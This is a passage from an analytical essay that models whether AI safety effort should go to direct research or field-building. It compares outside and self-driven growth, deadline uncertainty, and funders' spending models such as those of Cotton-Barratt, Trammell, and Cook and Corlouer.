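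Even so, soon work need not be worth far more than 3.3 times as much. If 25% growth lasted 45 years, the total-work ratio would be nearly 7,000, but nobody should expect it to last that long. The respondents may have expected fast growth that later stopped. They were also estimating relevant work, and someone who expects most research from the 2020s to be useless for AI in 2060 would give a lower ratio than a count of hours suggests.

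Ignoring past work also affects the implied growth rate. If the field had always grown at the same rate, the ratio would be e^(35g), and the median estimate would imply 6.6% growth instead of 4%.

Using midpoints affects the value of each kind of work more than the ratio between them. A unit of work is worth most if the deadline comes at the early end of its window, when the total is smallest, so Cotton-Barratt says to average 1/r over the possible dates. Suppose the soon deadline is equally likely to be 5 or 15 years away, and the later one 30 or 60. At 4% growth, averaging raises the value of both kinds of work by more than a third, but the ratio only rises from 10.3 to 10.8.

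On these estimates, outside growth affects how strongly the model favours soon work, but the longer time available is enough to make it more valuable even without growth. A field of constant size does 4.5 times as much work in 45 years as in ten, which makes soon work 1.5 times as valuable as later work. The field would have to shrink by about 2.5% a year for the two to be equally valuable.

### What follows for field-building

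The two answers differ by a factor of five (3.3 divided by 0.66), which directly affects the choice between field-building and research. For a single problem, the extra work that present work attracts is worth r/(n × h) times as much as present work's direct effect. On the median estimates, this ratio is five times as large for the later problem as for the soon one.

Cotton-Barratt concludes that work on the later problem is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, and that people should choose such work largely for that purpose. Early scenarios favour direct work, since long-term recruiting may not produce results in time. He finds it less clear how the value of attracting work compares with the direct value of work on the earlier problem. His estimates can't settle this, because they only compare one problem with the other.

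He expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. A simple way to explore the middle is to add the two effects together. Suppose a unit of soon work also leads to x further units by the soon deadline. If the feedback is equally strong for both problems, the medians imply that a unit of later work leads to 3.3x further units by the later deadline (the total grows ten times as large, but from a base three times as large). Then

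v(S)/v(L) = 2.2 × (1.5 + x) / (1 + 3.3x)

This assumes that a unit of present work on the later problem is as relevant as one done at the end. Work on the soon problem is better if x is below about two, and work on the later problem is better if x is above that. At the crossover, a unit of work on the later problem brings in about seven more units by its deadline, far fewer than the hundred hours Ord thought an early hour of movement building could produce. If present research is worth only a tenth of research done later, as he also thought plausible, the crossover falls to about 0.2 further units for work on the soon problem and 0.7 for work on the later one. Someone who accepts figures close to Ord's should therefore put more weight on the later problem, while a researcher whose work attracts almost nobody should aim at the soon one.

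Cotton-Barratt thinks the firmest lesson from the models is that neither problem beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one can beat a typical opportunity in the other. In a 2017 talk on the EA Forum, he recommended that the community divide its effort among several timelines, with most projects aimed at one main scenario. He thought people varied a lot in how much they could influence AI arriving within ten years, since some were already well placed to act and others would still be in training. For distant scenarios, he preferred to build institutions and communities that compound, and to leave the concrete problems to people who will see them more clearly.

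Forethought reaches a similar division of labour for reducing the risk of AI takeover. It suggests that experienced people who can do direct work immediately should focus on shorter timelines, while funders should focus on somewhat longer ones, because projects that can use a lot of money well take time to build. It also considers how the value of success depends on when AI comes, which the 2015 formulas treat as constant. Forethought estimates that a future without AI takeover is more valuable if full automation of AI research comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, by about 30% in one set of estimates and 50% in the other. Both differences are small compared with a tenfold difference in total work, but 50% would be enough to cancel a narrow advantage for work aimed at AI arriving soon.

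The report weakly supported more effort on early AI than people were making in 2015. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the fear of looking silly held them back. If someone correctly gives early AI a 1% chance, 99 times out of 100 it won't happen, and in retrospect the chance will seem almost zero. It's hard to ask a person to spend twenty years working on something that unlikely. The imbalance may since have reversed among people who work on AI risk. Ord thinks they already hedge strongly against early AI and may even be betting on it, though he says he can't see the full range of their work.

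### If growth stops before the deadline

Cotton-Barratt's self-driven model assumes that growth stays exponential until the later deadline. He doubts that it would, and says that this assumption pushes the model towards later work. An early boost becomes a shrinking share of the total once growth stops, as the ceiling calculations in the previous section showed.

A ceiling on growth has a large effect. With the same deadlines of 10 and 45 years, 20% continuous growth and a ceiling at ten times the field's present size, the field reaches the ceiling after 11.5 years, just too late to affect the soon problem. But a 1% boost now adds only 0.12% to the later total, and the self-driven ratio rises from 0.66 to about 5.6. Soon work is then clearly the better choice, even though all growth up to the ceiling is self-driven.

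Later work would keep its lead only if growth lasted for most of the 45 years: at least 35 years at 4% a year, 40 at 10%, and 42 at 20%. After that long at 20%, the field would be almost 5,000 times its present size. So if growth is self-driven, the case for later work holds only if growth is slow or the ceiling is extraordinarily high. A programme that raises the ceiling could still be worth a lot, but neither model includes one.

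A ceiling on the field's size weakens the outside-growth result. If the ceiling is ten times the present size, the ratio of total work is about 12 at 20% growth, close to the median estimate. At 50% growth it is about 6, because the field spends most of both periods at its maximum size. The ratio can't fall below 4.5 for a field that grows and then holds steady, so soon work stays ahead if the other medians are right.

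### Work that helps on both timelines

Both models treat the soon and later problems as independent. Cotton-Barratt calls this unrealistic, though he wasn't sure which way it shifts the answer. One commenter on his forum post suggested that funding research on the soon problem could create an environment that also produces more and better research on the later one. Forethought likewise points out that direct work for short timelines builds a research community, which can move to other problems if AI takes longer.

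If a unit of soon work also does as much for the later problem as t units of later work, the value ratio rises by t. The self-driven ratio becomes 0.66 + t, so soon work is worth more than later work if t is slightly more than a third. Later work may also help with the soon problem. If it carries over equally well, the ratio moves closer to one but stays below it, so soon work is worth more only if it carries over better than later work does. For example, if a fifth of a unit of later work carries over, nearly half a unit of soon work must carry over for soon work to be worth more.

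A commenter on Ord's essay expects work focused on short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, but expects less transfer the other way. This seems plausible for research skills and organisations. Someone who learns to run safety experiments for a 2028 deadline will still know how in 2040, whereas a school outreach programme would do almost nothing to help by 2028.

But publicity that recruits people quickly could still leave the field smaller when it is needed. In his EA Forum talk, Cotton-Barratt imagined people announcing that AI would definitely come within five years. If it were really 25 years away, many people would stop listening well before it arrived, and t in the formula would be negative.

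### If returns aren't logarithmic

Suppose the value of an extra unit of work falls as 1/r^a, where r is total work. Logarithmic returns correspond to a = 1, and a higher exponent means returns diminish faster. With the median estimates, the outside-growth ratio becomes 0.33 × 10^a and the self-driven ratio becomes 0.66 × 10^(a − 1).

| Exponent a | v(S)/v(L) with outside growth | v(S)/v(L) with self-driven growth |
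|---|---|---|
| 0 (no diminishing returns) | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 2.1 |

In both models, later work is better when a is below 0.48, and earlier work is better when a is above 1.18. Their results differ only between those values.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of hauling rubbish out of a yard, where each load takes about as much work as the one before. That is close to the top row, but little safety research looks like it. Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet of 100 problems, however, in which doubling the work cut the marginal value by a factor of only 1.4, corresponds to an exponent of 0.49. At that value, the outside-growth model gives work done soon barely any advantage. He was sceptical of the spreadsheet on this point, because its returns fall slowly only as the field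 runs out of problems and concentrates on the few that remain. Real fields usually find more questions as they grow.

Returns could also diminish faster than logarithmically. The EA Forum post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case in which lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude and researchers can roughly tell which are best. They pursue those first, and total progress approaches a limit, although it looks much like logarithmic progress over a wide range of effort. The two would be hard to tell apart from a field's early record, but the difference might reverse the self-driven result.

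If returns are not exactly logarithmic, the growth rate matters again even when all growth is self-driven, because the ratio of total work reappears in the formula. Faster growth makes the result more fragile. With the median ratio of 10, the exponent has to reach 1.18 before soon work is better, but with the ratio of 52 that comes from 10% growth, it only has to reach 1.11.

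## A worked comparison: one growth rate, opposite recommendations

Cotton-Barratt's models compare work aimed at early AI with work aimed at late AI, so they don't directly show whether someone should spend the coming year on research or on recruiting. To compare those options, we can build a small model from the same components, using illustrative round numbers, not estimates. In this model, if the field grows by 20% a year, research is the better choice when the growth comes from outside the field, and field-building is better when the field generates the growth itself.

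### The set-up

Suppose the deadline is either 5 or 20 years away, with a 50% chance of each. Returns are logarithmic in the total work done by the deadline, and we ignore any work done before today. A year of research counts as one unit.

A year of field-building produces no research, but it brings in 0.3 researchers who wouldn't otherwise have joined. In other words, ten such years bring in three people. The recruits start work three years from now and continue until the deadline, so the multiplier is

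0.3 × (years until the deadline − 3)

This comes to 0.6 units of work by the early deadline and 5.1 by the late one. We would choose research if we knew the deadline was 5 years away, and recruiting if we knew it was 20.

### Weighting the deadlines

The simple average of the two multipliers, 2.85, overstates the value of field-building relative to research because it ignores diminishing returns, which make a unit of work less useful by the late deadline.

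Write p for the probability of a deadline, W for the total work done by then and m for the multiplier. Under logarithmic returns, one extra unit adds a constant divided by W. Averaging over the two deadlines gives

value of research = constant × (p₅/W₅ + p₂₀/W₂₀)

value of field-building = constant × (p₅m₅/W₅ + p₂₀m₂₀/W₂₀)

Dividing the second line by the first cancels the constant and leaves a weighted average of the multipliers. Each deadline's weight is proportional to p/W, its probability divided by the total work done by then. Field-building is better if this average, which we call the score, is above one.

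In a footnote to his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt warns that the relevant quantity is the ratio of two expected values, which differs from the expected value of the ratio. The misleading 2.85 here is the expected value of the ratio.

The chance that the problem has no solution also doesn't affect the comparison. In the discussion under *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt explains that we can account for this doubt by multiplying the value of working on a problem by the probability that it is solvable. This reduces the value of research and field-building by the same proportion, unless the problem is more likely to be solvable by one deadline than by the other.

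### Three cases

The table gives total work in years of the field's present output. Growth compounds continuously, so a 20% rate adds about 22% over a year.

| | Total work by year 5 | Total work by year 20 | Weight on each deadline | Multiplier at each deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 5 | 20 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 20% outside growth | 8.6 | 268 | 0.969 and 0.031 | 0.6 and 5.1 | 0.74 |
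| 20% self-driven growth | 8.6 | 268 | 0.969 and 0.031 | 0.74 and 43.4 | 2.06 |

Without growth, the field does four times as much work by the late deadline as by the early one, so the early deadline gets four times the weight, although the two are equally likely. Field-building still wins, because 5.1 is large enough to count even at a weight of 0.2.

With outside growth, the recruits produce the same amount, but the field's total output by the late deadline is 31 times its total by the early one. The early deadline therefore gets almost all the weight, and the recruits will have worked for only two years by then, so direct research is the better choice.

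This result depends on uncertainty about the deadline. With a known deadline, both options are divided by the same total, which cancels when they are compared. Someone certain of a 20-year deadline should therefore prefer field-building by 5.1 to 1, whether a field of 100 people stays that size or grows to more than 5,000. Outside growth changes the advice only by shifting weight towards the earlier deadline, when recruits have had little time to contribute.

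In the first two cases, the score also equals 0.3 × (weighted average deadline − 3). The unweighted average deadline is 12.5 years. Weighting lowers it to 8 years without growth and to about 5.5 years with 20% outside growth. In the growth case, a person choosing between the options should therefore act almost as if the deadline were 5.5 years away.

In the third case the recruits bring in others, who bring in others again, and the whole line multiplies at 20% a year. The multiplier becomes

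0.3 × (e^(0.2 × (T − 3)) − 1) / 0.2

where T is the number of years until the deadline. For a field of 100 people, a year of research raises total work by 0.12% at the early deadline and by only 0.004% at the late one. A year of field-building raises it by 0.09% and 0.16%. Research gets 97% of its value from the early deadline, while field-building gets about two-thirds of its value from the late one.

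The gap between the two kinds of growth widens as the rate rises.

| Continuous growth rate | Score with outside growth | Score with self-driven growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 1.84 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 2.53 |

In the model, direct research becomes the better choice when outside growth reaches just over 10% a year. Forethought's range for the historical growth of the effective altruism community, 10–25% a year, gives scores from 1.03 down to 0.71. So someone who accepts every other number in the model could still reach either conclusion, depending on which growth rate in that range they use.

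In practice, growth mixes the two kinds. If half of a 20% growth rate is self-driven, the field still grows at 20%, but the group made up of the recruits and the people they bring in grows at only 10%, and the score is 1.06. The options break even when 8.75 of the 20 percentage points, or about 44% of the growth, are self-driven.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and recomputes all three cases.

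| Assumption | No growth | 20% outside growth | 20% self-driven growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.50 | 0.74 | 2.06 |
| A year of research also brings in 0.2 people | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Recruits start after one year | 2.10 | 1.34 | 3.82 |
| Recruits leave at 10% a year | 0.93 | 0.60 | 2.06 |
| Research loses relevance at 10% a year | 2.48 | 1.04 | 2.99 |
| Returns diminish within each year | 1.50 | 0.53 | 1.36 |
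| The early deadline has a 20% chance | 2.85 | 1.11 | 5.59 |
| Square-root returns to total work | 2.10 | 1.28 | 7.22 |

Self-driven growth gives the higher score of the two 20% cases in every row, but the score isn't always on the same side of 1 as in the original model.

### If research attracts people too

The change in the second row weakens the case for field-building the most. It also exposes a weakness in the original self-driven scenario. If the field's own members cause it to grow by 20% a year, each brings in 0.2 newcomers a year on average, but the original model gives a person who chooses research no credit for this.

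There are good reasons to credit research with some growth. Forethought mentions mentoring by researchers as one way the field compounds. In Cotton-Barratt's account of movement growth, direct work also shows that the people involved are committed and think the work is worth doing. Suppose a year of research brings in 0.2 people, who start after the same three years and multiply in the same way. Research is then worth more than field-building, 2.38 units against 2.06, even though all growth is self-driven.

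Field-building remains the better choice only if a year of research attracts fewer than about 0.15 people, roughly half as many as a year of recruiting. Without growth, the threshold is 0.10.

At the rates in the model, dedicated recruiters alone can't account for the field's growth, so researchers deserve some of the credit. If everyone in the field did nothing but recruit, each bringing in 0.3 people a year who needed three years before they could recruit, the field would grow at just under 18% a year. If new people could start recruiting after one year, growth could reach 20%, but about four in five members would have to recruit full time.

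So a field that generates 20% growth must have a source of newcomers that takes less effort per recruit. That source might be ordinary research, in which case the second row of the table applies. Or a few programmes might bring in far more than 0.3 recruits per year of effort, while the next person to try field-building does much worse. In that case, the original score of 2.06 could still be about right for the next person. We can't tell from the growth rate which of these is true, even when we know that the field caused all of the growth.

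### Shorter training and people who leave

A shorter lag helps most when the early deadline dominates. If recruits start after one year, they work for four years before the early deadline instead of two, which doubles their output. By the late deadline, the same change raises their output only from 5.1 to 5.7 units. With outside growth, the recommendation changes to field-building once the lag is shorter than about 2.1 years.

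People disagree about how long the lag is. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* doubts that people need five years of research before they can contribute, especially now that AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge. Lags of two and three years are both easy to defend, but they fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

Some trained recruits also leave the field. If they leave at a rate of 10% a year, the recruits' total output by the late deadline falls from 5.1 units of work to 2.5. Their output by the early deadline falls only from 0.6 to 0.54, because they have less time to leave. Attrition at this rate is enough to make research the better choice even in a field of constant size.

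The self-driven score doesn't change if the 20% growth rate already accounts for departures. Forethought similarly suggests adjusting a movement's growth rate for the risk that the movement fizzles out. But if the 20% counts only people who join, departures reduce net growth to 10%, and the score falls to 1.84.

Research can also lose value over time. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled how a funder should spread its spending over time, and allowed the stock of research to depreciate as AI paradigms change. If all research loses relevance at 10% a year, a unit done today is worth 0.61 units at the early deadline and 0.14 at the late one. Recruits' work loses less because they do it closer to the deadline. With outside growth, this depreciation moves the score from 0.74 to 1.04, almost exactly even. Ord's nearsightedness argument has the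 same effect. At 10% a year, research loses about 92% of its value over 25 years, roughly in line with the loss of more than 90% that he found plausible in 2014.

### Crowding within a year

In the comparison so far, an extra researcher adds one unit a year, however many others are working. In his 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord mentioned that work done in parallel may have diminishing returns. A hundred people can't always do in one year what ten people would do in ten, because some steps have to wait for others and the most promising projects already have enough staff. Cook and Corlouer likewise assume in their model that each additional unit of spending in a given year buys less progress than the last.

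In a simple model, the field's yearly output is proportional to the square root of the number of people working in it. Doubling the field then raises output by 41%. In a field growing at 20%, a researcher who joins in ten years adds only 37% as much as one who joins today.

With a known deadline 20 years away, this lowers the value of the recruits' work from 5.1 units to 1.8. At 50% outside growth, their work is worth only 0.56 units, so research is better even in this case. Outside growth no longer cancels out of the comparison, because the recruits arrive when the field is crowded, whereas the person choosing research works while it is still small.

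When the deadline is uncertain, crowding also partly offsets the loss it causes to the recruits. A large field wastes some of its effort, so less useful work accumulates by the late deadline, and that deadline's weight rises from 3% to 9%. The loss is still larger than this offset, so the outside-growth score falls to 0.53 and the self-driven score to 1.36, which is below the score with no growth.

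A square root may be too pessimistic for AI safety. Cook and Corlouer allow that accumulated research may make further research easier by opening more tracks that people can pursue in parallel. A field with many separate open problems would suffer less from crowding than one in which everyone is waiting for the same result.

### Different odds and different returns

Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so equal odds on 5 and 20 years are pessimistic by his standards. Putting 20% on the early deadline and 80% on the late one raises the outside-growth score to 1.11. The break-even probability for the early deadline is about 25%. This is a crude adaptation of Ord's view, since his distribution has a median of 2038 and a long tail.

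Under outside growth, field-building is therefore worthwhile only if the late deadline is about three times as likely as the early one. Lower odds would be enough if success by the late deadline were more likely or more valuable. For example, someone who considers the two deadlines equally likely would reach the same conclusion if they thought the problem was three times as likely to be solvable with 20 years as with 5. Forethought estimates that a future without AI takeover is between a third and a half less valuable if full automation of AI research comes by 2045 than if it comes by 2035, which if anything raises the odds needed.

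Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. He reasons that a one in five chance of being too late leaves the project with 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected. He adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this favours direct work more strongly than the risk of being too late does.

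Under the weighting rule with Ord's odds, a project that contributes nothing by the early deadline and one unit by the late one is worth 50% as much as a unit of research today if there is no growth. With 20% outside growth, it is worth 11%, so it would have to be about nine times as productive as research to be the better choice. If the late deadline is 12 years away, which is closer to Ord's median than 20, the project is worth 41% and needs to be only two and a half times as productive. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they account for timelines, since best options are often several times better than the runners-up. That guess is easy to accept if the project is worth 41% as much as research today, but much harder to accept if it is worth 11%.

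The last row of the table assumes square-root rather than logarithmic returns to total work, so the value of an extra unit halves each time the total quadruples, rather than each time it doubles. A little evidence supports this assumption for young fields. In his essay on logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields and followed a square root in new ones, though Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well a count of contributors measures progress.

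With square-root returns, the late deadline's weight under 20% growth rises from 3% to 15%, and field-building is then the better choice whether or not the growth comes from outside. If the value of an extra unit falls as 1/W^a, as in the previous section, outside growth favours research only when the exponent a is above about 0.68.

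## Growth as a return on saving: the spending models

Field-building can also be treated as saving, and direct research as spending. Suppose a community spends part of its stock of money, people and skills on direct work each year, and the rest grows. Doing one unit of direct work now then means giving up more than one unit later. The growth rate is the return on saving, and it is self-driven because it applies only to what the community has kept.

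A higher return looks like an obvious reason to save more. Whether it is one depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish.

### The best share to spend each year

The economist Philip Trammell works on patient philanthropy, the question of when donors should hold money back. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a textbook problem. Someone has a fixed budget, earns a constant return g on whatever they don't spend, and discounts the future at a rate d. If they spend x in a year, one more unit that year is worth 1/x^e, where the curvature e is 1 for logarithmic returns, as before. The best plan spends the same share of the remaining stock every year:

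share = (d − (1 − e)g) / e

For AI safety, d can stand for the yearly chance that the deadline arrives and makes any remaining savings useless. If d is 10%, the median deadline is about seven years away.

The formula holds because, on the best plan, moving a unit of spending from one year to the next can't improve the outcome. A saved unit grows at g but loses value at d, so the worth of an extra unit of spending must fall by g − d a year. Since that worth is 1/x^e, spending x must grow at (g − d)/e. The stock grows at g minus the share spent. With a constant share, the stock and the spending grow at the same rate, so the share is g − (g − d)/e, which is the formula above rearranged.

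The table shows the best share when d is 10%.

| Curvature e | Share to spend at 5% growth | Share to spend at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 8.3% | 13.3% |

Faster growth means each saved unit buys more later, which is a reason to wait. But it also makes the community richer later, when an extra unit will be worth less, and that is a reason to spend now. With logarithmic returns, the two effects cancel exactly. So people who agree that the field's resources will grow quickly can still disagree about whether this favours direct work today, if they disagree about how quickly returns diminish.

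At e = 0.7, the best share falls to zero when growth reaches 33% a year. Above that rate there is no best plan, because spending more slowly always looks better, even though never spending is the worst option. Trammell avoids this by requiring d to be larger than (1 − e)g. The paradox depends on growth lasting forever, so it's mainly a reason not to put a young field's growth rate into the formula.

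Mistakes about growth do limited damage in this model. If a funder plans for 5% growth, gets 20% and never adjusts, the effect is equivalent to losing about 19% of the budget at e = 0.7 and 12% at e = 1.5, with no loss at e = 1.

The formula also holds the price of progress constant. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, an essay in favour of saving, concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

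### When research accumulates

Trammell's formula values each year's spending separately. That suits malaria nets better than safety research, which accumulates until the deadline. Suppose instead that an extra unit of research is worth 1/R^e, where R is all the research done by the deadline, and that research doesn't get more expensive when the community does a lot in one year.

If g is above d, total research should grow by (g − d)/e a year, and the long-run share to spend is the same as before. A community that has done no research yet should first spend a lump sum to catch up. At 20% growth, the lump sum is 29% of the stock for e = 0.7, half for e = 1 and two-thirds for e = 1.5. If g is below d, the community gains nothing by waiting and should spend everything at once.

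When research accumulates in this way, raising growth from 5% to 20% is a reason to save resources for later, whatever the curvature. In the table above, a community with 5% growth spreads its spending over many years only because spending a lot in one year is wasteful. The harm from expanding research suddenly therefore matters as much as the growth rate. In AI safety, a sudden expansion would probably go quite badly, since most new projects need experienced people to run them.

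### Funders who disagree about the deadline

AI safety's funders disagree about timelines. Trammell's main result is about two funders who support the same public good but discount the future at different rates. In what he considers the most natural equilibrium, the less patient funder pays for everything until their money runs out, and the more patient one starts only then. Even a slight difference in discount rates produces this split.

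For example, two funders might have equal budgets and logarithmic returns but expect AI at different times. One thinks AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year (a median of 3.5 years), and the other thinks 5% (a median of 14 years). The first funder spends everything within 5.3 years, and the second starts spending only after that. The growth rate doesn't affect this timing.

If field-building counts as saving, funders with longer timelines should do more of it, partly because funders with shorter timelines are already paying for direct work. A difference in timelines has the same effect here as a difference in patience if each funder's beliefs stay fixed, but real funders change their minds. Also, if the shorter timelines turned out to be right, the funders with longer timelines would have put too much into field-building.

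### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer's model of when to spend on AI safety drops most of these simplifications. One funder controls all the money for AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence and saving. Influence means control over how AI companies and governments develop AI, whether through personal contacts or through legislation. The three stocks change as follows:

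- Money grows at a rate that can fall over time, minus whatever the funder spends.
- Research grows with spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much. About 3% of the stock becomes obsolete each year.
- Influence grows with spending raised to the power 0.2. It loses about a quarter of its value each year, and competition eventually makes it 50 times as expensive as in 2015.

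The model combines research and influence into a single number, preparedness. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, in which equal increases in preparedness multiply the odds of success by the same factor. If each increase doubles the odds, a 10% chance of success becomes 18%, then 31%, 47%, 64%, 78% and 88%. An increase raises the chance most when it is near 50%. The model then averages the chance of success over all the dates when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, and a computer searches for the spending plan that makes this average highest.

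The model's stock of research includes skilled safety researchers, and influence can include community building, so field-building isn't a separate activity. Saving means investing the money or encouraging people to earn more and donate. So when Cook and Corlouer advise faster spending, much of that spending could go to training programmes.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% of its AI risk money a year. The model's recommended rate for the rest of the 2020s was well above that. The last row gives ranges because the figures in their text differ slightly.

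| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022) | Median AGI in 2030 | Median AGI in 2040 | Median AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

With a 2030 median, the best plan is to spend faster if the problem is harder. Slower spending is better with the later medians, probably because the funder has time to save enough to get through the steep part of the curve. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan raises the chance of success by 39% (in relative terms) in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

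### Why faster growth led to faster spending

Cook and Corlouer ran the model with three growth paths for the funder's money. One was a constant 5% a year, another was 10% falling to 5% within about five years, and the third, their own guess, was 20% falling to 8.5% within about ten. Lower growth led to a lower spending rate, but they still advised spending more than the community did, and faster than the money was growing.

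Their research exponent by itself would suggest the opposite. Output proportional to spending^0.3 corresponds to e = 0.7 in Trammell's formula, and at that value lower growth is a reason to spend more.

The S-curve probably explains the difference. When Cook and Corlouer gave the funder ten times as much money, the best plan spent a much larger share of it each year, and the chance of success rose from 32% to 67%. With a tenth of the money, the chance fell to 9%, and the funder did better by saving until it could afford to reach the steep part of the curve. A funder whose money grows quickly has more to spend over its lifetime, so it can start spending to reach the steep part immediately. Near the top of the curve, returns diminish much faster than logarithmically, and there is little reason to keep a large reserve.

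The 20% growth estimate depended heavily on one donor. Cook and Corlouer based it on effective altruism's money growing from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. More than half of the later figure was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt a few weeks after they published. Without his fortune, the same calculation gives growth of 6–7% a year, close to their most pessimistic test. They had listed this kind of problem as a limitation, since their equations make money grow smoothly in proportion to what the funder already has, but much of the actual growth came from new donors with large fortunes. After preliminary experiments with a steady inflow of new funders, they doubted that this limitation would change their advice much. They did not report testing the loss of a large donor.

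The other inputs are guesses too. The model has about 40 parameters, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". In an addendum from November 2022, he drew nearly all of them at random from ranges he found plausible, and let the funder's capital shrink as well as grow. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. He warned that he had used few samples. These rates are still above what the community was spending, but well below the 12% in the middle of the table.

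### A stock of people, skills and trust

The second model in the same article is closer to the choice between field-building and research. Its stock consists of things that grow, including people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. In this model, field-building counts as saving. Cook and Corlouer call it crunching when the community spends the stock on direct work that soon loses its value, such as applying safety ideas to current AI systems or asking policymakers for favours.

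They assume that the stock grows by 40% a year at first, falling towards 20%, and that direct work loses value at a rate of 50% a year, so 37% of it is still useful after two years. As in the first model, doubling the rate of crunching produces 1.23 times as much direct work. They guess that the community would have a 25% chance of success if AGI arrived in a year when it spent half its stock.

In the model, the optimal share of the stock to spend on crunching each year is 5–10% if the median forecast for AGI's arrival is 2030, and up to about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. Taken literally, this means a community in 2022 that gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within eight years should have reserved at least 90% of its capacity for growth.

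In every case the heaviest crunching begins after AGI's most likely arrival date. This follows from the growth rate. If the stock grows by 20% a year and the chance of AGI arriving in a given year falls by only 5% a year, the community will have more to spend next year on a danger that is nearly as likely.

The results depend heavily on the chance that AGI comes very soon. Cook and Corlouer used a family of probability curves that start at zero in the present, so they give the first few years almost no weight. They say that giving those years more weight would raise the initial spending rate. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the advice to crunch at 3% or less doesn't fit his timelines, even though his median of 2038 is close to their middle case.

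A more basic problem is that the model treats crunching as using up the stock. Money and political favours do get used up, but a researcher who spends a year on direct work is still there at the end of it, often with more skill. Suppose a person's capacity would have grown by 40% over the year. In the model, if the community spends that capacity, it loses 1.4 people's worth next year. If the person stays, the community loses only the 0.4 they would have added, less than a third as much. At 20% growth, the loss is a sixth of what it is in the model. The model therefore probably underestimates how much direct work people should do, though it may be about right for a community deciding when to call in favours from a government.

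The first model has the opposite weakness, since it takes time to turn money into experienced researchers. Cook and Corlouer allow for a "fire alarm", a short period in which everyone knows that AGI is close and the funder can spend some of its reserves. They expect this last-minute spending to buy very little research, with an exponent of 0.05, so doubling it yields under 4% more. Anyone saving for a late push on research should therefore plan to turn the money into trained researchers well before the deadline.

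### Research by outsiders

In both models, all progress comes from the community's own resources, although academics and companies may also do safety research that nobody in the community paid for. Cook and Corlouer call their poor treatment of such research the biggest weakness of the main model, especially for people with long timelines, because outsiders then have decades to contribute.

They suggest two rough ways to include it. One lets the stock of research grow by itself at a fixed percentage rate, but this soon produces an explosion of research. The other raises the discount rate to reflect the chance that somebody else solves the problem and makes the funder's work redundant. They consider the second way unrealistic because the solution would take the funder by surprise.

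The second fix is better than they suggest, at least for a funder who is small compared with the field. Assume logarithmic returns to total research, a constant yearly chance d that the deadline arrives, and outside research that makes the total grow by h a year. A unit of research then loses value at a rate of d + h, because each year of delay brings a further chance of being too late and a more crowded field. Saving pays only if

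g > d + h

Outside growth has the same effect as an equal increase in the discount rate, d. If d is 10% and there is no outside growth, saving is worthwhile if it returns more than 10% a year. If outside growth is 20%, saving has to return more than 30%. A training programme that grows its resources by 20% a year is a good investment in the first case but a poor one in the second.

The strongest reason not to apply the spending models directly to AI safety today is that they make growth look like something the community gains by waiting, even if most of it would happen anyway.

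Cook and Corlouer argue that the omission matters less than it seems, because a funder can ignore outside research when there is little of it, and the funder's own schedule makes no difference when there is a lot. The second claim is too hasty, because even if a small funder's effect on the total chance of success is tiny either way, spending now can easily be worth several times as much as spending later, or the reverse.

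### Paying people to recruit

Neither of Cook and Corlouer's models explains where growth comes from. A model by Nuño Sempere, a researcher whom Trammell mentored on the project, does. Sempere (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, describes a movement with money and members. Members can do direct work, recruit, or earn money for the movement, and the movement can spend its money on direct work or recruiting, or invest it. In a longer draft paper, Sempere (2021), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, gives the growth equation, which in simplified notation is

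change in members = b × (money^k × recruiters^(1 − k))^s − c × members

Here money means the yearly budget for recruiting, c is the rate at which members leave or die, and b measures how easy recruiting is, which can change over time. The exponent s is below one, so doubling both the budget and the number of recruiters less than doubles the number of new members. Without this limit, the best plan could be to have recruits recruit others until the movement "takes over the world", as Sempere (2020) put it in an earlier draft.

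In that earlier draft's example, members leave at 5% a year, and five recruiters with $20,000 bring in about five people a year. With s at 0.44, doubling both the recruiters and the money yields 36% more recruits.

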